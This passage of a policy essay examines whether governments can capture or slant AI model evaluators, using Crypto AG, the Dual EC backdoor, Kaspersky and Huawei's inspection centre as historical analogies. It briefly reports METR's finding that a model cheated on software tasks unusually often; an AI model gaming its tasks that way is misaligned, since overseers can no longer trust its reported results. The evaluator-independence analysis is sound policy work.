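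It is as fair to ask whether the United States uses early access for attack as it is to ask this about China. A US government that sees a powerful model first has an opportunity much like the one that China's rules on software flaws give the Chinese state, and the National Security Agency is involved in the classified testing process. Nobody has shown that it uses the head start for attack.

The security case supports giving the government a limited head start. Trump's June executive order asked companies to share powerful models with the government up to 30 days before other partners, according to Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*. That gives officials some time for urgent repairs. The case for waiting is weaker once a model is on sale, as Opus 5.5 already was when the September request came to light, though a version without safeguards would still need protection.

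The June order is harder to defend on these grounds. It cut off cyber defenders in allied countries and foreign employees of American companies, as Chatham House noted in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some of those people would have been using the models to find and fix flaws.

### How choosing the evaluators changes the evidence

A government that controls access can choose among honest evaluators, so it doesn't need to capture one. Suppose half of all evaluators are thorough and pass 10% of dangerous models, while the other half have less skill or time and pass 50%. Both kinds pass 90% of safe models.

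| Who gets access | "Safe" report if the model is safe | "Safe" report if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough evaluators only | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Either kind, at random | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Less thorough evaluators only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

No evaluator lies in any of these cases, yet a "safe" report is five times as strong as evidence in the first row as in the last. How a government selects testers can strengthen the evidence as well as weaken it. A government that admitted only the most skilled testers, for good security reasons, would help readers, but they would still need to know how it chose.

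Evaluators might also soften their reports to keep their access, but they have been blunter than the British government. Officials played down the September request, and the minister in the Lords said it was not for her to discuss American export decisions, though ministers have to be diplomatic. METR, by contrast, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. UK AISI's December report was not reassuring either.

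Those findings were more awkward for OpenAI than for the White House, which already treats the models as powerful enough to restrict. An evaluator would need more independence from Washington to report that a model the government had cleared was dangerous, or that one it had restricted was harmless.

UK AISI's own government may have preferred an alarming result in December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw the findings early and, the day before publication, said it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. But the institute listed many caveats rather than writing propaganda for him, including that a fault in its own router had given the models a better starting position than it intended.

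### Telling a delay from a refusal or a gag

When no report appears, the public can't tell why. The evaluator's access to the model may have been delayed or refused. Or it may have finished its tests but need someone's permission to publish the results.

If a government delays a test, nobody outside the United States may find a danger until after the launch. If it refuses a test, that evaluator's findings are lost, though other evaluators may fill the gap. Conditions on publication damage credibility more, because whoever gives permission can see the results first and release only the convenient ones.

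| Case | What is publicly known | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Mythos 5.1 | US organisations only at release; Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access | Refusal or a long delay |
| UK AISI and the models of 22 September | White House request to let US agencies test first, reportedly dropped in October | Delay |
| CAISI's public reports after June | Unnamed sources said officials had told it to pause them | Condition on publication |

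The main reason to think that the first case might be a delay is Anthropic's remark about widening access, which the Greek news site Reporter carried. But Anthropic gave no date for this promise, so the question remains open. In the second and third cases, if the reports are right, the same White House office, that of the National Cyber Director, had a say both in what the American institute could publish and in what the British one could test.

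A published access record would let readers tell these situations apart. For each model and each evaluator, it would need to give:

- the dates on which the evaluator asked for access and got it, or was refused;
- who decided, and whether a law, a government request or the developer's own choice lay behind the decision;
- which version the evaluator received, for how long, and whether its safeguards were on;
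- the date on which testing ended;
- who could edit, delay or block the report, and whether they did so;
- where to find the report, or when someone will review the decision to withhold it.

After the June order, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for some of this in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026). They asked which outside evaluators had contributed to the decision, when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, and who would decide when to restore access.

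The date on which testing ended is especially useful, because readers can treat a missing report as a warning only if they know the test has finished. Suppose an evaluator that is right 90% of the time publishes all its "safe" reports but only half of its "unsafe" ones. A finished test with no report is then nine times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (0.45 / 0.05). Reports also go unpublished for reasons unrelated to the result. If that happens to a fifth of them, the ratio falls to about 2.3 (0.56 / 0.24), so a missing report is still some evidence that the model is unsafe.

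The need for secrecy is a weak objection to such a record, because dates and names wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. A developer may want to hide the existence of an unreleased model, but the record could be published the day the model launches.

A rough version of such a record already exists for two models. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Parliament can't count on quick answers. The same month, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on behalf of a group of MPs, possibly the same committee, that UK AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet. It would be better if developers and evaluators each routinely published a record, so that readers could spot a test that one of them had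 left out.

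## Two cases in which hidden state influence was real: Crypto AG and Dual EC

Nobody has shown that a government secretly controls an AI evaluator, but similar suspicions about makers of encryption have proved right. American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Later the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, promoted a method for generating random numbers, called Dual EC, that almost certainly had a hidden weakness. NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI, included Dual EC in an official standard.

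### A cipher company with two secret owners

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, opened Crypto AG in the Swiss canton of Zug in 1952. The company sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right settings can read them, to governments that couldn't build good ones themselves. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF used internal CIA and German documents to reveal the company's hidden ownership. Greg Miller, the Post's reporter, described his findings in NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*.

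American influence over the machines began well before the purchase. Hagelin was a friend of William Friedman, the NSA's chief cryptologist, and in the 1950s they reached an unwritten understanding about which customers could buy which machines. Papers collected by the National Security Archive (2020) include a 1957 report by Friedman on plans for machines with several levels of security. "West-oriented" countries would get the most secure machines, friendly neutrals such as Finland would get weaker ones, and countries of "doubtful orientation", including India, Indonesia and Egypt, would get weaker ones still. Each level would have its own instructions, secretly marked to tell them apart. Some customers may therefore have received sound machines with instructions for using them insecurely.

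Electronics replaced gears in the 1960s, and Hagelin knew much less about electronics. The NSA offered him designs it could break. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company in equal shares. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. According to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*, the CIA stayed until the company's liquidation in 2018.

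Crypto AG sold "strong" devices and "weak" ones, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with a realistic effort. A former employee, using a false name, explained the difference in Der Spiegel's *Wer ist der befugte Vierte?* (1996). Some customers got a weaker cipher. In more delicate cases, the machine hid extra information in the encrypted message that let anyone who knew the trick work out the key.

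The weak machines gave their secret owners valuable intelligence. During the 1978 Camp David peace talks, the Americans read the Egyptian delegation's messages to Cairo. They also read Iran's messages during the later hostage crisis, though this didn't free the hostages. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they distrusted a Western supplier and could make their own.

### Who noticed, and why it didn't matter

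At any one time, only the chief executive and one or two board members knew who owned Crypto AG. The engineers and salesmen believed they worked for an ordinary company. When the company wanted to hire Mengia Caflisch, a gifted mathematician, in the late 1970s, the American agencies objected that she was too clever and would find out. She did find flaws in the ciphers. Managers rejected the fixes she and her colleagues proposed, and she eventually left.

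The most thorough account of what the Swiss authorities knew is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and that it deliberately weakened the machines it exported. The army's signals office suggested testing a machine sold abroad, but it didn't get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later the office reported that it had found only a mismatch between the circuits and the manual, and could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

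So government specialists couldn't settle the question even when they had a machine to examine. Text from a weak cipher can look as random as text from a strong one, and a flaw that an examiner finds may be an honest mistake.

The police tried again after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in March 1992 and questioned him for nine months about the machines. Bühler knew nothing of the tampering. He was freed after the company paid a ransom of about a million dollars, which Miller says came from the Germans. The company then dismissed him. In 1994 the police interviewed Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Two of them described tampering, and the rest had heard only rumours.

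Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG, and it was collecting technical details so that it could break the company's weak machines itself. But it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. The police closed the case in 1995 without finding the owners. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, they gave it a letter summarising the inconclusive result. A worried customer could easily have thought the letter cleared the company.

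GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, because their intelligence service later got its information with American consent. This conclusion is easy to believe because a parliamentary body gains little by blaming its own state. GPDel also judged the leaked CIA history of the operation authentic, but found that it got several details about Switzerland wrong.

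### What ownership records could have told a customer

A customer who looked up the owner of Crypto AG in its early years would have found a holding company in Liechtenstein. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two researchers who advised the 2020 investigation on technical matters, explains that this company appeared to be owned by an entity belonging to a local law firm. The holding company's real owner held bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper, and the law firm did not discuss its clients.

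Hagelin set up Crypto AG's ownership through a Liechtenstein entity around 1950 to save tax, twenty years before the CIA and the BND bought him out through another one. The company had been just as secretive about its ownership under Hagelin, so that secrecy was weak evidence of espionage.

Reporters did find some clues. Der Spiegel found that in 1982 a board member based in Munich, Eugen Freiberger, had held all but 6 of the 6,000 shares. Another board member said he had represented the German company Siemens, where several of Crypto AG's managers had worked. Crypto AG called the reports of manipulation "pure invention" and said a foundation guaranteed its independence. The Swiss police, who had far greater powers than a customer, traced the ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital and got no further.

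A careful customer could thus have learned that somebody was hiding the owner and that there was German money in the company, but no intelligence service appeared in these records. A rule requiring companies to list every shareholder above a certain percentage might have produced Freiberger's name, which a reader might have mistaken for a complete answer. Customers need to know who ultimately controls the shares. If a company won't say, even one with a respectable address, they should treat its ownership as unknown.

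Switzerland fared better than most of Crypto AG's customers. GPDel was satisfied that the company never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities, and attributed this partly to their ability to examine the devices and influence the designs. The Swiss also had inside information from their intelligence service, so examination alone doesn't explain the outcome.

GPDel concluded that the government can get secure encryption only from companies that develop and make their devices in Switzerland, and preferably have Swiss owners. Its own findings make this look too optimistic, because another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal government, including the intelligence services. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), on the website Electrospaces, uses Swiss broadcasting reports to identify the manufacturer as Omnisec and says the bank UBS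 was also a customer. The government closed the security gap because it had people who could recognise an insecure device, which seems to have mattered more than the maker's nationality.

Suspicion could also mislead customers. Miller reports that American intelligence helped spread false stories that machines made by Gretag, a Swiss rival, couldn't be trusted. A government that believed these stories might have bought from Crypto AG to be safe. Rumours about an AI evaluator's ties deserve the same scrutiny as the evaluator, especially when they come from someone who wants another evaluator to get the work.

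### A random-number method with a possible master key

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A typical random number generator holds a secret number called its state. At each step it uses the state to produce an output, then replaces the state with a new one. Outsiders may see some of the outputs, but they must never be able to work out the state.

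The NSA proposed Dual EC to American standards committees in the early 2000s, and in 2006 NIST published it as one of four approved generators. It was much slower than the other three and relied on two fixed values, P and Q, whose origin the standard didn't explain. When John Kelsey of NIST asked about Q in 2004, a colleague on the project replied that Q was in essence a public key, and that the NSA had rejected the idea of choosing it more openly.

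In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a cryptography conference. They showed that whoever chose P and Q could have kept a secret number linking the two and used it to predict everything the generator would produce. They were careful not to accuse NIST of doing this on purpose. Bruce Schneier publicised the problem that autumn and advised people not to use Dual EC.

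A toy version shows how the secret number works. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so you keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23. The designer picks h = 5 and a secret d = 3, then publishes h and g = h^d. Since 5^3 is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, g = 10. From a state s, the generator outputs h^s and moves to state g^s.

Start from state 4. The output is 5^4 = 625, which leaves 4. (That it equals the state is a coincidence.) The next state is 10^4 = 10,000, which leaves 18. A stranger sees only the output, but someone who knows d can raise it to the power 3 and get 64, which also leaves 18. The trick works at every step:

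| Secret state | Public output | Next secret state | Output raised to the power d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5^4 = 4 | 10^4 = 18 | 4^3 = 18 |
| 18 | 5^18 = 6 | 10^18 = 9 | 6^3 = 9 |
| 9 | 5^9 = 11 | 10^9 = 20 | 11^3 = 20 |

The last two columns always agree because g = h^d, which makes g^s equal to (h^s)^d, the output raised to the power d. After seeing a single 4, the designer can predict the 6, the 11 and everything that follows.

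In the toy example, anyone could find d by trying 1, 2 and 3. The real Dual EC replaces the numbers with points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. Repeatedly adding a point to itself replaces raising a number to a power. Q corresponds to h, and P, which is d times Q, corresponds to g. The smallest curve in the standard has about 10^77 points, and nobody knows a practical way to find d from P and Q. But a designer can pick d first and use it to calculate either point from the other instantly.

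The real generator also outputs only one coordinate of a point, with the first 16 bits cut off. An eavesdropper who knows d therefore has to try 2^16, or 65,536, possible values for the missing bits. A computer can do that quickly, and the eavesdropper can find the right value by checking the guesses against the next piece of output.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

Dual EC stayed in the standard for six years after the talk. In September 2013, The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times reported that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor, and that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC.

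That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default generator in RSA's BSAFE software. RSA had used it as the default since 2004, two years before NIST approved it. RSA denied ever making a contract with the intention of weakening its products.

A panel of outside experts then reviewed NIST's work on cryptography and, in July 2014, advised the agency to hire more cryptographers so that it could consult the NSA without having to defer to it. NIST had removed Dual EC from the draft of a new edition of its standard that April, and it published the final version in 2015.

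Nobody outside the NSA has produced d, so there is no direct proof that the agency kept it. The agency could have generated the points honestly and thrown d away. But the unexplained points, the memos and the reported payment together make an innocent explanation unlikely.

Even a government that trusted the NSA had reason to object to Dual EC. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used it in some of its firewalls with its own Q. In 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in those firewalls, and researchers found that intruders had replaced its Q in 2012. If the intruders chose a Q for which they knew the secret number, they could have read customers' traffic. They needed to change only one value because Dual EC already had room for a hidden key.

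### How honest laboratories certified it

A company that wants to sell encryption to US federal agencies generally needs a certificate under the government standard FIPS 140. Accredited laboratories, most of them private, do the testing. They check a random-number generator by giving it fixed starting values and comparing its outputs with the correct ones, so a faithful copy of Dual EC passes.

A laboratory could therefore truthfully certify that a product followed the standard. It couldn't find out whether anyone held d, and the certificate didn't cover that question. The standard described how to generate new points, but companies seeking the certificate had to use the published ones, so a company that made its product safer by replacing them would not have qualified.

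The tests could also miss simpler problems. The certified version of OpenSSL, free encryption software used across the web, had passed them despite a bug that stopped Dual EC from working at all. Its developers announced the bug in December 2013.

More testing of this kind wouldn't have helped. A correct copy of Dual EC passes whether or not the NSA can predict its outputs, so on that question a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. A pass from a second or third laboratory with no tie to the United States would also have a ratio of 1. Replication guards against careless or dishonest laboratories, but competent and honest ones would also have passed a correct copy.

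An AI evaluator can end up in the same position if a state chooses the benchmark. Suppose a ministry adopts a hacking benchmark that covers attacks on websites but leaves out attacks on power stations, because its own intelligence service wants to use models for those. Evaluators in five countries could run the benchmark honestly and agree that a model scores low. Their reports would be accurate but wouldn't show whether the model could switch off a city's electricity. An evaluator in this position should specify that the score applies only to that benchmark, say who chose the tasks, and avoid the word "safe".

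A slanted benchmark is easier to catch than the back door in Dual EC, but only if the questions are public. An engineer who reads the questions can notice that none cover power stations, whereas nobody can work out the secret number d from Dual EC's published points.

Cryptographers partly address the problem of unexplained constants by taking them from a source that leaves the designer little freedom, such as the first digits of pi. They call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". A state could similarly publish a large pool of tasks and use a public lottery to pick the ones that count toward the official score. The pool could still be slanted, so evaluators should be free to add their own tests and publish the results beside that score.

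### Why two cases don't give a rate

Crypto AG and Dual EC show that a state can secretly control a trusted supplier or shape a trusted standard, so the chance of capture is not zero for any evaluator. But the two cases are little help in estimating how high that chance is, because we know of them only through leaks and persistent reporters.

Two known cases don't show how common secret state control is, because that depends on what share of cases is discovered. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations hold positions of this kind and two have been found to be under secret state control. If half of all such arrangements are discovered, there were probably about four, or 0.4% of the total. If only one in fifty is discovered, there were probably about 100, or 10%. The share discovered may well be small, since fifty years passed between the purchase of Crypto AG and the publication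 of the documents that proved it.

A little evidence suggests that weakened cipher machines were fairly common. In 2007 GPDel received a government fact sheet stating that many manufacturers built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind this. Even a reliable figure for how many cipher machines were weakened wouldn't apply to AI evaluators. Breaking a foreign ministry's codes gives a state years of secret messages, while controlling an evaluator might give it an early look at a model or a convenient report.

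The sample is also skewed by country. Both cases are mainly American because American documents leaked, so they don't show whether Russia or China does such things more often or less often than the United States.

Both cases show that a supplier's being based in a neutral or friendly country is poor protection. Crypto AG's Swiss address helped to sell its machines, and its customers included Belgium, a NATO ally of both secret owners. Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA* named Israel, Britain and two neutral countries, Switzerland and Sweden, as countries that knew of the operation or received some of its secrets. A customer who asked a Swiss or Swedish government expert for a second opinion might have been asking someone whose own intelligence service benefited from the weakness. Similarly, the independence of a neutral country's AI evaluator depends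 partly on what that country gets from the states whose models the evaluator tests.

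## Inspection as an answer to suspicion: Kaspersky and Huawei

Switzerland escaped Crypto AG's weak machines partly because its own experts could examine what it bought. Two companies have since offered inspection as an answer to suspicions about their governments. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, let outsiders read its source code. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, paid for a laboratory in England to examine its products. The laboratory found hundreds of flaws, but no inspection could show what either company's government might order it to do later. The United States banned Kaspersky's software, and Britain told its phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks.

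### The American directive of 2017

Antivirus software has to read almost everything on a computer, and it often sends suspicious files back to its maker. On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to find Kaspersky's products within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 and start removing them after 90. The directive did not cover the company's training or its threat intelligence, meaning its reports on hackers and their methods (CISA, *BOD 17-01*). The procedure in the Federal Register (2017) gave Kaspersky until 3 November to respond. In November Congress passed a broader law barring federal agencies from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services.

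In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, the appeal judge Tatel (2018) summarised the reasons a department official gave Congress: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence; Russian law let intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks; and antivirus software has very broad access to the computers it protects.

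Only the ties concern what Kaspersky's people had done, and the public evidence for them is thin. Members of Congress cited reports that the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had studied at a KGB cryptography institute and worked for Russian intelligence before starting the firm. Like the military service of Irregular's founders, that is weak evidence of whom he works for now. The heads of six American intelligence agencies told a Senate hearing that they wouldn't install Kaspersky's software on their own computers. They may have had good secret reasons, but the public can't weigh those. Tom's Hardware's *Citing Russia Fears, DHS Bars Federal Use Of Kaspersky Products* mentioned older claims that the company had worked on tools to help Russia "hack the hackers". Kaspersky Lab (2017) denied having "inappropriate ties with any government".

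Three weeks after the directive, the Wall Street Journal reported a more specific allegation, that Russian hackers had stolen secret files from the home computer of someone who worked for the NSA after spotting them through his Kaspersky software. Kaspersky replied that in 2014 its software had flagged NSA hacking tools on a computer and copied an archive containing them to the company, as it would with any suspicious file. It said Eugene Kaspersky then ordered staff to delete the archive. Even by Kaspersky's account, the software had unintentionally sent American secrets to a Russian company. Whether the Russian state ever saw them is still in dispute.

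Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial, and lost in November 2018. Judge Tatel wrote that Congress could act on a "not insignificant probability" of serious harm without proof, and that Russia might exploit the software with or without the company's cooperation. The judges considered only whether the ban was a precaution or a punishment. They had to accept the company's factual claims as true at that stage, and they did not find that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

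### The 2024 ban and the argument from Russian law

In June 2024 the Commerce Department extended the ban to private customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) prohibited Kaspersky from making new agreements with American customers as of 20 July and from sending updates to existing customers as of 29 September. Kaspersky announced that it would start closing its US business on 20 July (International Trade Insights, 2024).

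The bureau first considered Russia's legal power over Kaspersky. The company develops its software largely in Russia, and its founder and majority owner lives there. Russian law obliges companies to help the security service, the FSB, when it asks, and Kaspersky did not dispute that this applied to it. The bureau then considered what Kaspersky could do if ordered to help. Its software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach everything on the machine. The company could copy files, plant malicious code in an update, or withhold an update to leave a chosen customer exposed to a known attack.

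The public text gives no example of Kaspersky doing any of this. Its evidence of hostile intent concerns the Russian state, and the bureau's detailed reply to the company is in a confidential appendix. Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions with Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination* explains that the bureau alleged misconduct in a separate measure, which put three Kaspersky companies on a trade blacklist for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. A reader can regard that allegation as unproven and still accept the ban, because the argument from Russian law doesn't depend on it.

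If a government's legal power to compel a company were reason enough to reject its software, hardly any country could buy security software from abroad. American law, too, can force some companies to help intelligence agencies in secret, for example under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The bureau also relied on two points that do distinguish one supplier from another, Russia's record of attacking American computers and the depth of the software's access. Tatel had similarly accepted that Congress could reasonably see Kaspersky's ties to Russia as different in degree and kind from those of other firms that operate there.

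The bureau exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence, training and advice where they are "purely informational or educational". CISA's web page on the older directive wrongly states that the 2024 ban has no exceptions. The exemption makes sense, since a report about hackers has no access to the customer's computer, and the customer can check or ignore it.

### Opening the code, moving the data and hiring auditors

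Kaspersky responded to suspicion in October 2017 by announcing the Global Transparency Initiative. It had three main parts, each addressing a different worry.

Kaspersky opened review centres, beginning with Zurich in 2018, where officials and customers could read its source code, build the program from it and compare the result with the version on sale. A review could expose a crude back door, or a released program that didn't match its code. It was less likely to catch a deliberate weakness disguised as an ordinary programming mistake, and the bureau pointed out that Kaspersky's engineers could design one. A review also couldn't cover updates written after it.

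Kaspersky also moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland. The bureau acknowledged that by 2024 Swiss servers stored and processed the threat data from Kaspersky's North American users. Russian police could no longer get that data by seizing a machine in Moscow, but the bureau concluded that staff in Russia would still have remote access to it under the company's proposals. Kaspersky answered that they could see only data that didn't identify anyone. The bureau replied that this was an internal policy, which the company's leaders could change at will, and that the licence terms let the software collect device identifiers and locations.

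Kaspersky also underwent outside audits. In 2019 one of the big four accounting firms examined how the company develops and releases its threat-detection databases and what prevents unauthorised changes. Such an audit is good evidence that one rogue employee would struggle to slip in a change. It is much weaker evidence about changes ordered by the chief executive, because those would be authorised.

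None of this dealt with the risk that Kaspersky would withhold an update. Inspectors can examine only the code a company sends. Customers in different countries could compare when their updates arrived, but they would learn of a delay only afterwards. The bureau cited withheld updates as one of its reasons for rejecting Kaspersky's proposals, and the company doesn't seem to have had a good answer.

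### A record of exposing hackers on several sides

Kaspersky's research is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company always serves Moscow. Kaspersky said in its lawsuit that it had investigated and disrupted attacks by hackers who spoke Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, including groups with suspected links to Russian intelligence. This is the company's own account, but much of the research is public, including work on Turla, a group that Western governments attribute to the FSB.

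Kaspersky has also exposed Western operations. In 2012 it described Flame, spying software that The Washington Post attributed to the United States and Israel. In 2015 it described very skilled hackers it called the Equation Group. Kaspersky named no country, but former NSA employees and many outside researchers linked the group to the NSA. Some people in Washington therefore had a motive unrelated to protecting federal computers for wanting Kaspersky gone, though that doesn't reduce the risk to those computers.

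Kaspersky's published research is fairly good evidence that it didn't slant its findings. A firm under Russian government control would probably have kept quiet about Turla, and other researchers could check what Kaspersky published about Flame. But the research is almost no evidence about leaks, because a company could publish excellent work on Russian hackers and still have to hand over a customer's files when the FSB asked.

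### China's instruction of January 2026

In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security software from roughly a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet of the United States and Check Point of Israel. The stated worry was that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad.

The United States applied the same reasoning to Kaspersky. Security software has broad access to the computers it runs on, its maker answers to a foreign government, and that government might exploit this access. Anyone who accepts this argument from the United States has to take it seriously from China too, particularly as documents leaked by Edward Snowden gave China plenty of reason to suspect American intelligence. As in the American case, the instruction isn't evidence that any of the firms had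 done what the authorities feared.

The notice's exact scope is unconfirmed because Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how many companies had received it, so calling it a nationwide ban would be wrong. The procedures also differed. The US government gave Kaspersky a chance to reply before publishing its decision and some of its reasons, and Kaspersky could challenge the earlier measures in court. The American and Israeli firms had much less to respond to because the text of the notice was not public.

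### The British centre that Huawei paid for

Britain tried a more demanding form of inspection with Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to examine the equipment that Huawei sold to British phone companies. Huawei owned and funded the centre, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

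But the British state controlled most of the important parts of the centre's work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes the arrangement. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, approved the list of products to test. All staff needed the same level of security clearance as intelligence officers, and new recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

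The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, which was set up in 2014, and a Huawei executive was his deputy. Officials and phone companies held other seats. The board normally worked by consensus, but GCHQ made the final decision when members disagreed. All the members, including Huawei's, agreed the 2018 and 2019 reports, so the reports' harsh findings are hard to dismiss as British propaganda. But Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, since its British sales depended on keeping the government's trust.

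GCHQ's role could worry Huawei's customers outside Britain, because an agency that spies on foreign communications was learning about weaknesses in equipment used around the world. Critics object to China's rules on software flaws mainly for the same reason. However, the centre did pass its findings to Huawei's engineers, who could then fix the weaknesses for all customers.

### The yearly audit of independence

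Each year the board commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The British government was to pay for the audit, and the auditors held the same clearance as the centre's staff. They examined the budget, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to test, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results.

The auditors' findings were mundane. In the audit for 2017, they found no record that the NCSC had approved the test plan, and not every senior manager had signed off the budget. On four occasions, Huawei had also taken longer than the agreed 12 weeks to supply hardware. The auditors reported late deliveries again the next year. They rated the problem low because the schedule had some slack, but it matters because a company can weaken a test without tampering with the result, by supplying what the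 testers need too late.

Ernst & Young's audit did not assess the competence of the staff, the quality of the tests, who had access to the building and computers, or whether the overall arrangement made sense. The NCSC reviewed technical competence separately. The audit covered only independence from Huawei, so it gave no evidence on whether GCHQ slanted the results, as a reader in Beijing might suspect.

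The centre's independence also needed continued attention. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) noted a delay in issuing the letter that authorised the centre to operate independently. It also reported that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to analyse during 2020. The board was still satisfied overall, but it stressed that contracts and negotiations should not unduly restrict that choice.

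### Was the inspected code the code in use?

In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board was content that any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could give "only limited assurance". One of the main reasons was a gap between the code the centre read and the software phone companies ran.

Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of instructions that a machine carries out. The centre studied source code because people can read it far more easily than a binary, but the phone companies received binaries that Huawei had built in China. Unless the centre could show that a given binary came from the code it had read, Huawei could in principle have shown the centre harmless code and sent the phone companies a binary built from different code.

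Huawei's headquarters had at first sent the centre only a subset of the source code. It sent everything again by December 2017, three months ahead of schedule, and every new package contained more code than before. A worse problem was that the centre couldn't reliably reproduce Huawei's binaries when it tried to build products from the code, and Huawei's own engineers had the same trouble. After a great deal of work on four pilot products, they could build one of them repeatedly.

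According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), no British phone company could use that version, and the centre had not finished validating the other three. The centre had found leftovers from old builds on the machines, tools that could turn the same code into different binaries, and components with identical version labels but different contents. The NCSC and the centre decided it would be better to redesign the build process from scratch than to keep matching products one at a time.

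Carelessness explains the disorder better than an attempt to hide a back door does, because the disorder ran through everything and made Huawei's own work harder. One version of its mobile base station software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, the free encryption software, in four different versions. The next had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. However, a company that wanted to hide a back door might welcome a build process that nobody could reproduce. Programmers had also redefined the names of some safe functions so that they called unsafe ones, which looks less innocent. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that the programmers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

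The NCSC did not believe that the defects it had identified came from interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed there were no back doors in its equipment. The report doesn't support that claim, because the NCSC was referring only to the defects it knew of and had just explained that nobody could be sure the code it inspected was the code in use. The findings aren't evidence of Chinese spying either, though some people cite them as such.

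Huawei had a fairer point when it challenged its competitors to accept the same inspection, as the South China Morning Post reported. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in 2018. Without a similar count for another supplier, that number can't show that Huawei was worse than its rivals. Some of the criticism is valid without a comparison, though, because Huawei's programmers were breaking the company's own coding rules.

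The board also cautioned that "limited assurance" didn't mean British networks had become less safe, and said phone companies could plan better because they knew about the flaws. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. By 2021 the board saw sustained progress on several specific problems, including matching code to binaries, but no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

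### How a reproducible build works

A reproducible build is one that anyone can repeat to get exactly the same binary. The developer has to record everything that affects the result, including the source code, the exact compiler version and settings, and any components from other companies. The developer also has to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the date or the order in which a computer lists its files.

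Suppose a program stores the time it was built. A copy built at 10:00 then differs from one built at 10:01, even though the source code is identical. An inspector usually compares files by their hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the file changes. The two hashes won't match, and the inspector can't tell this harmless difference from a back door without taking the files apart. Once the developer removes the timestamp, these two hashes match, and any other mismatch needs an explanation.

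With such a build, the centre could have closed the gap in four steps:

1. read the source code and look for flaws;
2. build the binary from that code on its own machines;
3. compare the hash with that of Huawei's official release;
4. compare it again with a copy taken from equipment in a phone company's network.

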